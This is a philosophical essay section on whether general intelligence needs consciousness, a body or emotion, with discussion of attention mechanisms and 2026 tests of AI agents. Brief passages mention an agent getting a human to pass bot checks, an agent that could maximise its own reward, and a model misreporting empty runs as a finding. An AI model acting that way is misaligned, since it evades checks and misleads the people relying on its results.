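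In 2022 Arthur Juliani and colleagues examined this theory and two others in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines*. Information generation theory holds that consciousness lets the brain simulate situations that are not present. Attention schema theory holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which helps it control that attention. The researchers found that each theory connects consciousness to some aspect of general intelligence, and that AI researchers had begun to build parts of all three into their systems. They proposed the goal of building an agent capable of mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones.

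John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had already sketched a design with some of these functions in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), his reply to Penrose. His robot stores its beliefs as sentences. One part of its memory, which he called its consciousness, holds the sentences it is currently using. A sentence has to enter this area before the robot can reason with it, the results return there, and new sentences crowd out older ones. The robot also observes itself. It can notice that it does not know a telephone number, keep a journal of its past beliefs, and answer the question "Why don't I believe P?"

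Current language models perform some of these functions, though not all equally well:

- **Global availability.** A model can use anything in its context, including its own earlier working, for any later step. An intermediate result can help it finish a proof, write a program or answer a question. This resembles McCarthy's design, although a long context has room for far more than people can hold in mind at once.
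- **Simulation.** Models can describe what would happen if someone took a different course, and agents use such predictions to revise their plans. For its own past, an agent has only its context and saved notes.
- **Self-monitoring.** This was real but unreliable in the models that Anthropic tested in 2025. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. Its network had in fact estimated the total and worked out the last digit along separate paths. In another test, researchers planted the pattern for a concept in the network's activity, and the best model noticed and named it about 20% of the time.
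- **A model of its own attention.** There is little evidence either way. A language model's attention mechanism selects which earlier tokens to use, but selecting them is not the same as keeping track of the selection.

The claim that intelligence needs certain functions of consciousness may be largely true. A system that could not combine information from different sources or notice its own mistakes would do badly at most long tasks. But in people those functions come with experience, so studies of people cannot easily show whether experience itself contributes anything. If a machine can perform the functions without experience, then general intelligence needs those functions but does not need consciousness in the sense of having experiences.

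### Intelligence without consciousness

Many researchers who connect consciousness with life now think a system can be intelligent without being conscious. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) writes that today's AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways, and treats whether they are conscious as a separate question. Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi conclude in a *Nature* article, *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (October 2026), that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. They distinguish intelligence from consciousness, question whether computation is enough for consciousness, and draw on theories that consciousness depends on what a system is made of.

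Seth and colleagues can use language models as a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires consciousness only if they have an independent reason to think that the models are not conscious. Otherwise, someone who accepts the claim can argue that the models are intelligent and must therefore be conscious. Chess programs and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are less controversial examples of competence without consciousness, but each is specialized for one task. For general intelligence, Seth and colleagues have to rely on their arguments about computation and physical material.

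Damasio's work on feeling leads him to separate intelligence from consciousness also. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), an interview about his new book, *Natural Intelligence and the Logic of Consciousness*, he says he thinks consciousness arises from feelings such as hunger and pain, which reflect the state of a living body. He rejects the common view that it is a product of advanced intelligence. His friend Francis Crick insisted that it must come from the cerebral cortex. Damasio's main evidence against this is that the patients he studied who had lost consciousness completely all had damage to the brainstem, which receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut. He says large injuries to the cortex impair consciousness but do not abolish it in the same way.

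The evidence is weaker than Damasio suggests. The brainstem also keeps the rest of the brain awake, so damage there could abolish consciousness even if experience arises in the cortex. If he is right, a simple creature can be conscious without being very intelligent, but it does not follow that a system can be very intelligent without being conscious. He believes that human thinking developed out of feelings, but this does not settle how a machine might come to think. According to Shermer (2026), in *Why Consciousness Needs a Body*, he also leaves room for a machine consciousness fundamentally different from ours.

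The neuroscientist Steve Fleming accepts that fluent language can fool people into seeing a mind where there is none, but he objects to how Seth and colleagues separate intelligence from consciousness. They define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions". Fleming (2026) points out in *Unconscious by default?* that, on this definition, anything a psychologist could measure in an AI system counts as intelligence, so no capacity can ever count as evidence of consciousness, however closely it resembles consciousness in people. Yet researchers have learned about human consciousness by comparing what people do with and without it, and have linked it to functions such as global availability, self-monitoring and agency. Fleming also finds it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness depends on overlooked details of biology while planning and imagination do not.

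Seth and colleagues can answer that they never meant to judge consciousness by performance, and that their other two arguments do not depend on the definition. But the definition also makes their separation of intelligence from consciousness much harder to defend. If intelligence includes every function, then their claim that it does not need consciousness implies that no function does, including noticing one's own mistakes or reporting a pain. Chess programs and AlphaFold are not enough evidence for that. If intelligence means competence at solving problems, the examples fit better, and researchers can investigate whether flexible competence needs functions such as self-monitoring. Fleming suggests how they might detect a mere imitation of such a function. If a chess program fails spectacularly when someone adds a row to the board, its skill was shallower than it looked. Similar changes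 to a task might expose a system that only appears to monitor itself.

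## The opposing view: intelligence needs none of these

Anil Seth and his colleagues separate intelligence from consciousness, and functionalists separate it from bodies and emotions as well. They hold that a system is intelligent because of what it can do or compute, whatever it is made of. A person, a brass adding machine and a phone can all add 36 and 59, because procedures for addition work in brain tissue, brass or silicon. Functionalists think the same is true of reasoning, planning and learning. If they are right, a body or an emotion contributes to intelligence only through what it does, and something else might do the same thing.

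### From symbols to a general measure

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. Such a system stores physical patterns that stand for things, and builds and changes them by following rules. An ordinary computer is one example, and they thought the human mind was another. They meant that a large enough system of this kind, suitably organised, can be generally intelligent, and that nothing else can be. So although they opposed Dreyfus, they also claimed that intelligence requires something. Language models support the claim that symbol systems are sufficient, since they run on ordinary computers. They fit less well with the claim that symbol systems are necessary, because the networks work with long lists of numbers to which no programmer assigned a meaning.

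Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, dropped all conditions on a system's inner workings. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent acts, and the environment sends back observations and a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. An agent's intelligence is then a weighted total of its results in every environment that a computer program could describe:

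Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earned the full reward in the third and nothing elsewhere would score 0.125, while a generalist that earned half the reward in all three would score about 0.44. By the full measure, the chess computer Deep Blue is less intelligent than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

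Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of simplicity. The measure is also a theoretical ideal that can't serve as a practical test, because no program can compute K for every environment.

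Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". In their view, understanding, consciousness and emotion matter only if they affect performance, in which case the measure already accounts for them. They add that emotion may well affect performance. Their definition of "intelligence" therefore rules out the constitutive claims by stipulation, but it leaves open whether anyone can build a high-scoring agent without emotion.

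Ned Block objected to purely behavioural definitions of intelligence by imagining a machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table. The machine converses perfectly, yet seems to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how a machine succeeds. Other functionalists can say that intelligence depends on the computation as well as the output, and that looking up an answer is the wrong kind of computation. No real system could store such a table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. So a real system that converses well on new subjects must be doing something other than looking up replies.

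### A thinker without senses

Legg and Hutter's agent still receives observations. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether thinking needs even those. He challenges the claim that only a being that can sense, or once could, can think. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted this claim for human beings but not for all thinkers, since they believed that God and the angels think without senses.

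Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses, bodily sensations or mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. This seems coherent, and he argues that what seems coherent is possible unless there is a reason it is not. One such reason would be a discovery that sensing is part of the hidden nature of all thinking, much as water turned out to be H₂O. He considers several theories that might provide a reason, including grounded and embodied cognition, but finds good evidence only that *some* concepts are partly sensory, which is likely for "red" but not for "two". He notes that even Barsalou, a leading defender of grounded cognition, allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory basis.

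Chalmers concedes that a pure thinker could not fully grasp redness, pain or loudness, and arguably not walking or dancing either. It could not single out an object in front of it as "that". It could think of Barack Obama only as whoever fits some description, because nothing connects it to him. A thinker that could read and write text would avoid some of these limits, because it would get the name "Obama" from a community of speakers who are connected to him. Its grasp of red would still be incomplete. Chalmers also thinks that a human born without any senses would very probably never learn to think. He argues only that a lack of senses does not prove that language models can't think, not that they do.

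If the argument works, it refutes the constitutive claim about the senses. It doesn't refute the developmental or practical claims, because a thinker that philosophers can coherently describe may still be impossible to build or raise. It also doesn't show that thought is possible without consciousness, since Chalmers describes his pure thinkers as conscious. General intelligence also requires more than having thoughts. A pure thinker that proves theorems has to choose which of endlessly many conclusions to pursue, and Ronald de Sousa thought that people need emotion to make this kind of choice.

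### Four properties and no body

Ma and Narayanan take on general intelligence as a whole. They collect five well-known definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, and look for properties that would satisfy all of them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience.
2. Prediction needs neither a body nor grounding, because language models predict text very well from statistical patterns alone.
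3. To understand cause and effect, an agent has to act and observe what changes. The environment must follow consistent rules, but it can be digital.
4. To learn from experience, an agent needs feedback about which results are better and a way to improve. Programs without bodies have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by this route.
5. Motivation needs a ranking of situations as better or worse, which grounding can provide.
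6. So an agent can be intelligent without a body.

Even if a bodiless agent can have each property separately, it might not be able to have all four together. Ma and Narayanan address this with a thought experiment about a software agent that has to earn money online. It sells code fixes and small programs, works out which pay best, and asks a human helper to transfer money or get past bot checks. Companies already run broadly similar agents, so the combination is plausible. But someone who counts emotion as part of intelligence will reject the first premise. Ma and Narayanan classify emotion, consciousness and the creation of new goals as human properties rather than parts of intelligence, but they say little to persuade anyone who disagrees.

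The premise about motivation is the weakest. Grounding connects symbols to things, but it does not make any of those things good or bad. A camera can connect the word "fire" to fires without giving a robot a reason to avoid them. In Ma and Narayanan's own example, a model learns what is better from human ratings, and the ranking comes from the raters' preferences. So motivation needs a source of value in addition to grounding. In animals, that source may be the need to stay alive. In Legg and Hutter's framework, it is the reward, which they place in the environment for convenience. They admit that the reward may belong inside the agent, as pain does in people, but an agent with full control of its reward could give itself the maximum.

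Ma and Narayanan are also inconsistent about goals. They describe motivation as the force that "sets goals", yet the human sets the goals in their thought experiment, and they say that intelligence does not require an agent to create its own. They could answer that the agent sets smaller goals to reach the one it is given. Motivation would then be the ability to pursue a goal that someone else supplies. With that change, and a reward or instruction as the source of value, their argument still holds for competence, but it does not address Damasio's question of whether anything matters to the agent.

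A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, raised a more practical doubt. Prediction and learning from rewards may be enough, or machines may also need something like the "older, messier, more multi-dimensional systems" that influence how people learn. An animal has to balance hunger, tiredness, fear and curiosity, whereas training usually combines everything into a single score. It would take experiments, rather than a definition of intelligence, to show whether a single score can produce equally flexible behaviour.

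### The claim that models are already there

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy and linguistics to computer science, published an article in *Nature* titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" and answered yes. They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning gold medals at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that models had reached the first two.

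*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes a reply to the objection that intelligence needs a body. The reply calls this requirement an anthropocentric bias. It argues that people would consider an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, and likewise a brain in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. The reply concludes that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence".

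These examples count against the claim that an intelligent being must be able to move, but much less against the other claims about bodies. Will Conner pointed out in the comments on Daily Nous that Hawking was an embodied human who pursued his own goals. Hawking had also moved normally until his early twenties, so his case doesn't bear on the developmental claim. Readers who imagine the alien or the brain in a vat may likewise assume that it once learned about the world through a body.

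Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it anthropocentric to require tasks that involve movement. Chen and his co-authors could reply that controlling one's muscles is not a cognitive task. But then they need to explain which tasks are cognitive, and Feser (2026) objects in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that they never do. He argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence".

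The philosopher Tim Maudlin revived Block's look-up table in the same comments. He also argued that the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a machine. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people have been making realistic imitations. This is a good reason to distrust fluent conversation, because developers train models on human conversation, but a weaker reason to dismiss a new proof, which has no human original to imitate and can be checked by a computer. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus makes the more testable criticism that high benchmark scores are not the same as real-world flexibility.

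### The argument from existence

If Chen and his co-authors are right, there is a short argument against the claims that general intelligence requires a body, emotion or consciousness. Let X be general intelligence and E be any of the three.

1. If X requires E, then nothing has X without E.
2. Language models have X and lack E.
3. So X does not require E.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. Someone who defends the claim that X requires E can therefore respond in three ways: deny that the models have X, argue that they have E after all, or weaken "requires" so that the models are no longer a counterexample. Each of the older views has one response that suits it best.

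| View | Escape | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Deny X | No machine can yet cope with a cluttered home |
| Enactivism | Deny X | Nothing matters to a system that does not keep itself alive |
| Penrose | Deny X | The models prove theorems without understanding them |
| Searle | Deny X | Running a program is not enough for understanding |
| Harnad, Bender and Koller | Find E | Images, ratings and tested code may supply some grounding |
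| Simon and Minsky | Find E | Software can interrupt itself and manage competing goals |
| Global workspace theory | Find E | A model's context makes information widely available |
| Dreyfus | Weaken "requires" | A network needs a body only if nobody teaches it human standards |
| Grounded cognition | Weaken "requires" | The theory is about human concepts |
| Damasio | Weaken "requires" | The evidence is about how human beings decide |
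| Kadambi and colleagues | Weaken "requires" | Models would work better and more safely with embodiment |

The claim that models are not intelligent is testable if the critic names something they cannot do, as Brooks does, but untestable if no performance would change the critic's mind. Feser compares AI to stage magic. However good the trick, the audience knows it is not real magic, because the conjuror uses ordinary methods. He presents this as a conceptual point that needs no weighing of evidence. But the comparison assumes what he needs to prove, because everyone agrees that sleight of hand cannot produce real magic, while whether computation can produce real intelligence is the question in dispute. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, asks for evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. No machine that its builders fully understood could pass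 this test, and neither could people once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

The search for E inside a model can lead to discoveries, such as internal states that function as emotions. It becomes uninformative if the defender stretches the definition of E to fit whatever system succeeds. As Chalmers notes, text input counts as a sense if a sense is any input system. If a server also counts as a body, then every computer with a keyboard has both, and the requirement excludes nothing. In the borrowing argument, a variation on this strategy, the bodies and feelings are those of the people who wrote the training text.

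Defenders can often reasonably weaken the claim that intelligence requires emotion or a body, but they are left with a smaller claim, such as that human beings may well need emotion to decide well even if machines do not. The smaller claim is untestable if its defender says only that "true" general intelligence will eventually need a body, without naming a task that would show it. Bakshi denies that high benchmark scores alone show that a model has met his requirements, but he makes his view testable with five predictions, each with a named family of benchmarks and a result that would prove the prediction wrong.

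## Have language models solved the relevance problem or borrowed the solution from people?

Dreyfus thought that a program working from explicit facts could never identify what matters in an ordinary situation, because every rule for picking out the relevant facts would need another rule for when to apply it. Language models now pick out relevant facts well enough to talk sensibly about almost anything. According to the borrowing argument, they can do this only because people with bodies and needs had already worked out what matters and left a written record of it. To judge that argument, we need some idea of how models select what is relevant and how well they do it.

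### How attention works

Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through dozens of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to the vector of each later one. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, a reading of machine learning through Heidegger, gives the standard formula:

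Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

- **Q, K and V** are tables with one row for each token. The rows are the token's query, key and value, and the network computes them by multiplying the token's vector by three grids of weights that it learned in training.
- **QKᵀ** holds a score for each pair of tokens. To get the score, the network multiplies each number in one token's query by the matching number in the other token's key and adds up the results.
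- **d_k** is how many numbers a query or key contains. Longer vectors tend to produce larger scores, and dividing by √d_k corrects for this.
- **Softmax** turns a token's scores into positive shares that add up to 1. A score of s gets a share proportional to e^s.
- Multiplying by **V** mixes the tokens' values in those proportions.

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) propose the sentence "The candle melted the plastic cup because it was too close" as a test. They think people see at once which object was too close, while models guess. The test is odd because if the candle is too close to the cup, the cup is also too close to the candle. The meaning of "it" would be clear if the last word were "hot", which must describe the candle, or "thin", which must describe the cup.

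Suppose that d_k is 2, that the first number in each vector has to do with heat and the second with flimsiness, and that only the two nouns count. (These numbers are invented. Real queries and keys are much longer, and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings.) If the query for "hot" is (2, 0), the calculation goes as follows:

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ √2 | e^s | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
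| candle | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.9 | 0.94 |
| cup | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |

If the value of "candle" is (5, 1) and the value of "cup" is (1, 5), the result is 0.94 × (5, 1) + 0.06 × (1, 5), or about (4.8, 1.2). The network adds this to the vector for "hot", so later layers work with a vector that connects the heat to the candle. If the last word is instead "thin", with the query (0, 2), the shares swap and the cup gets 94%. Each layer of a real model runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned weights, and therefore its own criterion of relevance.

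A transformer gets its queries and keys by multiplication, whatever the text is about, and the calculation for each token ends after a fixed number of layers. It doesn't look up a rule about candles or have to choose a frame first, so there is no regress. Shakeri, who sides with Dreyfus on most other matters, grants this.

Attention finds what is relevant partly by brute force. In its basic form, it compares every token with every earlier one, which means about 5 billion comparisons per head for a text of 100,000 tokens. The relevance problem was to find what matters without checking everything. Knowledge learned in training, however, is spread through the weights, and the network does not search it item by item. An agent may also have to decide which of a thousand files to open, and attention can't compare text that is not yet in the context. The agent chooses by generating a command with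 the same learned weights, so the regress does not return here either, but it may well open the wrong file.

Avoiding the regress does not guarantee good choices. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the Predictive Mind*, raises a similar doubt about theories that the brain works by reducing errors in its predictions. He thinks it is unresolved whether these theories can explain how people establish relevance and switch flexibly between contexts. Tests can help to answer this question for language models.

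### Distraction, long texts and long tasks

The pair of sentences about the candle is a Winograd schema, named after Terry Winograd, the language researcher who lost faith in rule-based AI. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such schemas as an alternative to Turing's test because he thought answering them would require common sense. By 2019 a language model could answer about 90% of a standard set of these schemas.

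Models were easier to confuse when the irrelevant material had nothing to do with the question. In early 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added stray remarks to mathematics problems. A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The same year, Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one useful sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. For instance, to say who had been to Dresden, a model had to notice a sentence about someone living next to the city's Semper Opera House. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 99% on short texts to 70% on texts of 32,000 tokens.

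One reason length may make this harder is that the shares in the formula have to add up to 1, so every irrelevant token takes a little. If the sentence about the candle came with 1,000 other tokens, each with a score of 0, the candle's share would fall from 94% to less than 2%. This dilution is not inevitable, because a network can learn to produce larger scores and has many heads and layers.

Newer models cope with much longer tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model it released in autumn 2026, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task. Another test, the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, puts players into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to discover what matters, including the goal. In the same announcement, the foundation's Greg Kamradt said that Astra beat the human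 baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of the levels. Dreyfus would have found this result hard to explain, because nobody told the model which features of the games were relevant. But someone designed each game to be solvable, so there was always something definite to find.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real paid projects from freelance platforms. According to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, the best agents were still completing fewer than 5% of them to a professional standard in mid-2026. That figure predates the models released that autumn, and a project can fail for reasons unrelated to relevance.

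### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning an experiment. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model had roughly the same resources as a new employee, including a workspace and a Google account, and one attempt at each task without help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement, and Mantell and Stewart name designing informative experiments and interpreting results as weak points.

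In some of the failures, the models plainly didn't pick out what mattered. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but it produced a chart so full of information that it communicated very little. Epoch's designer made a simple one. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, when a careful researcher would have suspected a problem with the experiment.

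Epoch published another round in November, with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch's employees do meet the standard, so Papert's complaint that Dreyfus compared machines with people who never miss anything does not apply here.

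In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think this pattern is general. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified results and what it can do on open-ended ones. They say most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks. When they had agents do open-ended research instead, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

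One explanation is that a proof checker reduces the need to judge relevance. Thousands of agents can pursue useless ideas for a proof, as long as one idea works and the checker, Lean, confirms it. No program can determine which of ten true results is the important one. The famous proofs of 2026 may therefore make models look better at judging relevance than they are. Finding those proofs still required a good deal of such judgment, because no number of agents could find a long proof by trying steps at random.

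Other reports from the same month are consistent with this. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes a study in which 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research that was less original than human work and still needed human guidance. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. The gaps are also shrinking. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

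Models solve much of the relevance problem, and they do better when someone has already decided what counts as success. According to the borrowing argument, even this partial ability came from people.

### The option Dreyfus missed

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*, approach the question through chess. They show that when Dreyfus classed chess as a game that computers could not master in practice, he was arguing by elimination. He considered three ways in which a computer might play well:

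- **Exhaustive search.** The computer follows every line of play to the end. Claude Shannon, who wrote an early paper on computer chess, estimated that there are at least 10^120 possible games, so this is hopeless.
- **A shortcut.** In the game of nim, players take turns to remove any number of matches from a single row, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can write the number of matches in each row in binary and add up the columns without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Anyone who always leaves a total of zero will win. With rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches (011, 100 and 101), the total is 010. Taking two matches from the row of three leaves 001, 100 and 101, and the total is 000. Nimrod, a computer at the 1951 Festival of Britain, played this way and never looked ahead. Nobody knows of a similar shortcut for chess.
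- **Rules of thumb.** The computer discards moves that look pointless, such as giving up a queen for a pawn. But these rules hold only when other things are equal. Dreyfus thought that experts know when to break them and cannot put that knowledge into further rules.

Martin and Williams point out that he overlooked a fourth option, using records of what experts did. Deep Blue stored 700,000 games by strong players. When it reached a position that had occurred in one of them, it looked up the move the player had chosen and how the game had ended. It gave the move a bonus that depended on how often players had chosen it, how highly they were rated, and whether commentators had marked it as good or bad. Sometimes it played the move without calculating anything. The players never had to explain their moves, so the program could use skill they could not have put into rules.

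Martin and Williams regard ChatGPT as a larger version of the same thing. The text it learned from is a record of people's intelligent behaviour, and people supply more intelligence when they write prompts. Martin and Williams doubt that the model is intelligent by itself, and prefer to think of it as the machine part of a "cyborg" that includes the people.

Martin and Williams are right that Dreyfus's list was incomplete, and the omission explains much of why language models succeeded where hand-written rules failed. But the comparison with Deep Blue leaves out an important difference. Deep Blue's records helped only when a position had occurred before, which seldom happens after the opening. Otherwise it had to search. A language model meets new sentences all the time, and no table could hold all the replies, so it has to learn something from the record that also applies to new cases. People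 do this too. As Martin and Williams say, expert players build on centuries of other people's games, and nobody concludes that a grandmaster's judgement is only borrowed.

Ackermann and Emanuilov defend a stronger version, in which models that seem to reason are recycling traces of human reasoning. They therefore expected models to do badly with causal stories that are rare in text, such as one in which a man spills coffee on a remote control and later can't turn on the television. Current models explain this story easily. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that later training can remove particular errors, but they say it only masks a limit that the design can never overcome. If they treat every success as masking, a model's success can't be evidence against their view.

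### Shakeri's reply on Dreyfus's side

Shakeri accepts that transformers find what is relevant, but argues that computing relevance is not the same as caring about it. In Heidegger's account, things matter to people because their lives are finite, which gives their choices a weight they can't escape. A model that fails in training starts another attempt. Shakeri concludes that a model can work out what is relevant to its goal but has no position from which to question that goal.

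Shakeri's examples include a hospital system that minimises costs by denying care to expensive patients and a recommendation system that maximises engagement by promoting outrage. Unlike such a system, which feels no discomfort, a manager in charge of it might feel that something was badly wrong, even while following instructions, and ask whether anyone should pursue its goal.

But these systems had one narrow measure of success and no way of representing anything else. A language model asked to design the hospital's policy can point out that minimising costs will harm the sickest patients. Shakeri could answer that the model is repeating what people have said about such policies. That may be true, but the model has still recognised that the goal is bad, which Shakeri says AI cannot do. Shakeri would then have to claim that the recognition means nothing to the model. This is a constitutive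 claim about what real understanding of relevance involves, and better performance cannot refute it. Shakeri comes close to accepting this by offering the absence of care as a diagnosis of what kind of thing an AI system is, rather than as a rival to the technical explanations of its failures.

A more testable version of the claim is that noticing a problem depends on caring whether the result is true. Someone who cares has a reason to be bothered when 22% of the runs come back empty. If models keep missing such problems while their other abilities improve, caring may contribute something that training on success does not. If ordinary training fixes this, then people may need to care in order to notice such problems, but machines do not.

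### Learning without human examples

In chess, a system has learned what matters without human records to learn from, contrary to the borrowing argument. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with the rules and random moves and played millions of games against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusted its network to predict better which moves were promising and who would win. Within hours it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which moves to consider. Dreyfus attributed this selective judgement to human experts, but AlphaZero acquired it without having a body or needs and without copying experts.

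A system can also borrow from people at first and then learn on its own. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind system, learned first from human games of go and then by playing itself. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Commentators took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

Language models have followed a similar path. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that it trained on problems with checkable answers without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%, and it increasingly went back to check its own steps. However, it had already learned from a vast amount of human text, in which people also check their steps. In each of these cases, people supplied something:

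| System | What people supplied | What the system found without a human example |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Rules, the goal, 700,000 games, much of the scoring method | The moves it calculated in new positions |
| AlphaZero | Rules, the goal, the design of the network and search | All of its judgement about which moves are good |
| R1-Zero | Language, general knowledge, problems and their answers | Its own routes to the answers |
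| Claude and the Riemann hypothesis | Language, existing mathematics, the conjecture, Lean, guidance from a mathematician | A crucial step in the proof |

The rules of chess fix in advance everything that can affect the result. AlphaZero had to learn which of those facts matter, but it did not have to consider anything outside them, such as whether its opponent had quarrelled with somebody that morning. Dreyfus's horse race has no such list of permitted facts. For open situations like that, every successful system so far has started from human language.

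Some recent tests try to separate what a model has learned from people from what it can work out for itself. Mantell and Stewart describe one that uses *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game that people have written a great deal about since it came out nearly ten years ago. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic level but 17% at the hardest. To find out whether it relied on what people had written, the testers also had it play the sequel, which came out in 2026. It won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest level, which is easier than the original's. Prior knowledge was therefore not the only source of its success. The best human players win an estimated 85% of games at the hardest level of the original and 95% at that of the sequel.

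Models have also begun to learn from their own experience during a task. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game.

Language models have done much worse at inventing research methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to improve a training procedure. Their results were compared with those of a recent human method, unknown to the models, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. This fits the borrowing argument, but Papert's complaint does apply here. The human method was a published success, and most researchers who set out to invent a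 training method don't produce one as good.

### What borrowing can save

People cannot defend the practical claim by arguing that language models borrowed their solution, because a design that learns from human text is still feasible. They cannot defend the constitutive claim this way either, because the source of an ability is usually not part of the ability itself. For example, a person who learned to cook from a book can cook. To defend the constitutive claim, they have to argue, as Shakeri does, that the models lack something now, whatever their history.

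The argument helps only a revised version of the developmental claim. Dreyfus and his brother had said that a network learning from its own experience would need a humanlike body to generalise as people do. The revised claim is that somebody in the chain of teachers must have had a body. In one sense this is trivial, since engineers with bodies also built pocket calculators, and nobody concludes that arithmetic requires a body. The claim is interesting only if it means that the sense of what matters could only have come from creatures with needs, and that anything else can acquire it only from them.

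This is most plausible for the tasks models are still worst at, such as judging which theorems are worth proving or which result belongs at the top of a report. Those judgments depend on what people want to know, so a model has to learn about people to make them. Whether a proof is valid does not depend on anyone's needs, and models can find valid proofs that no person had found. But human bodies and needs matter to those judgments because the subject is what people want to know, and an intelligence that dealt with other subjects might not have to learn about them. Nobody has built a system that started without human text, in a world where nobody had fixed beforehand what could be relevant, and still came to cope with new situations as well as people do. Such a system would refute even the revised claim.

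## How much about bodies and the physical world can be learned from text?

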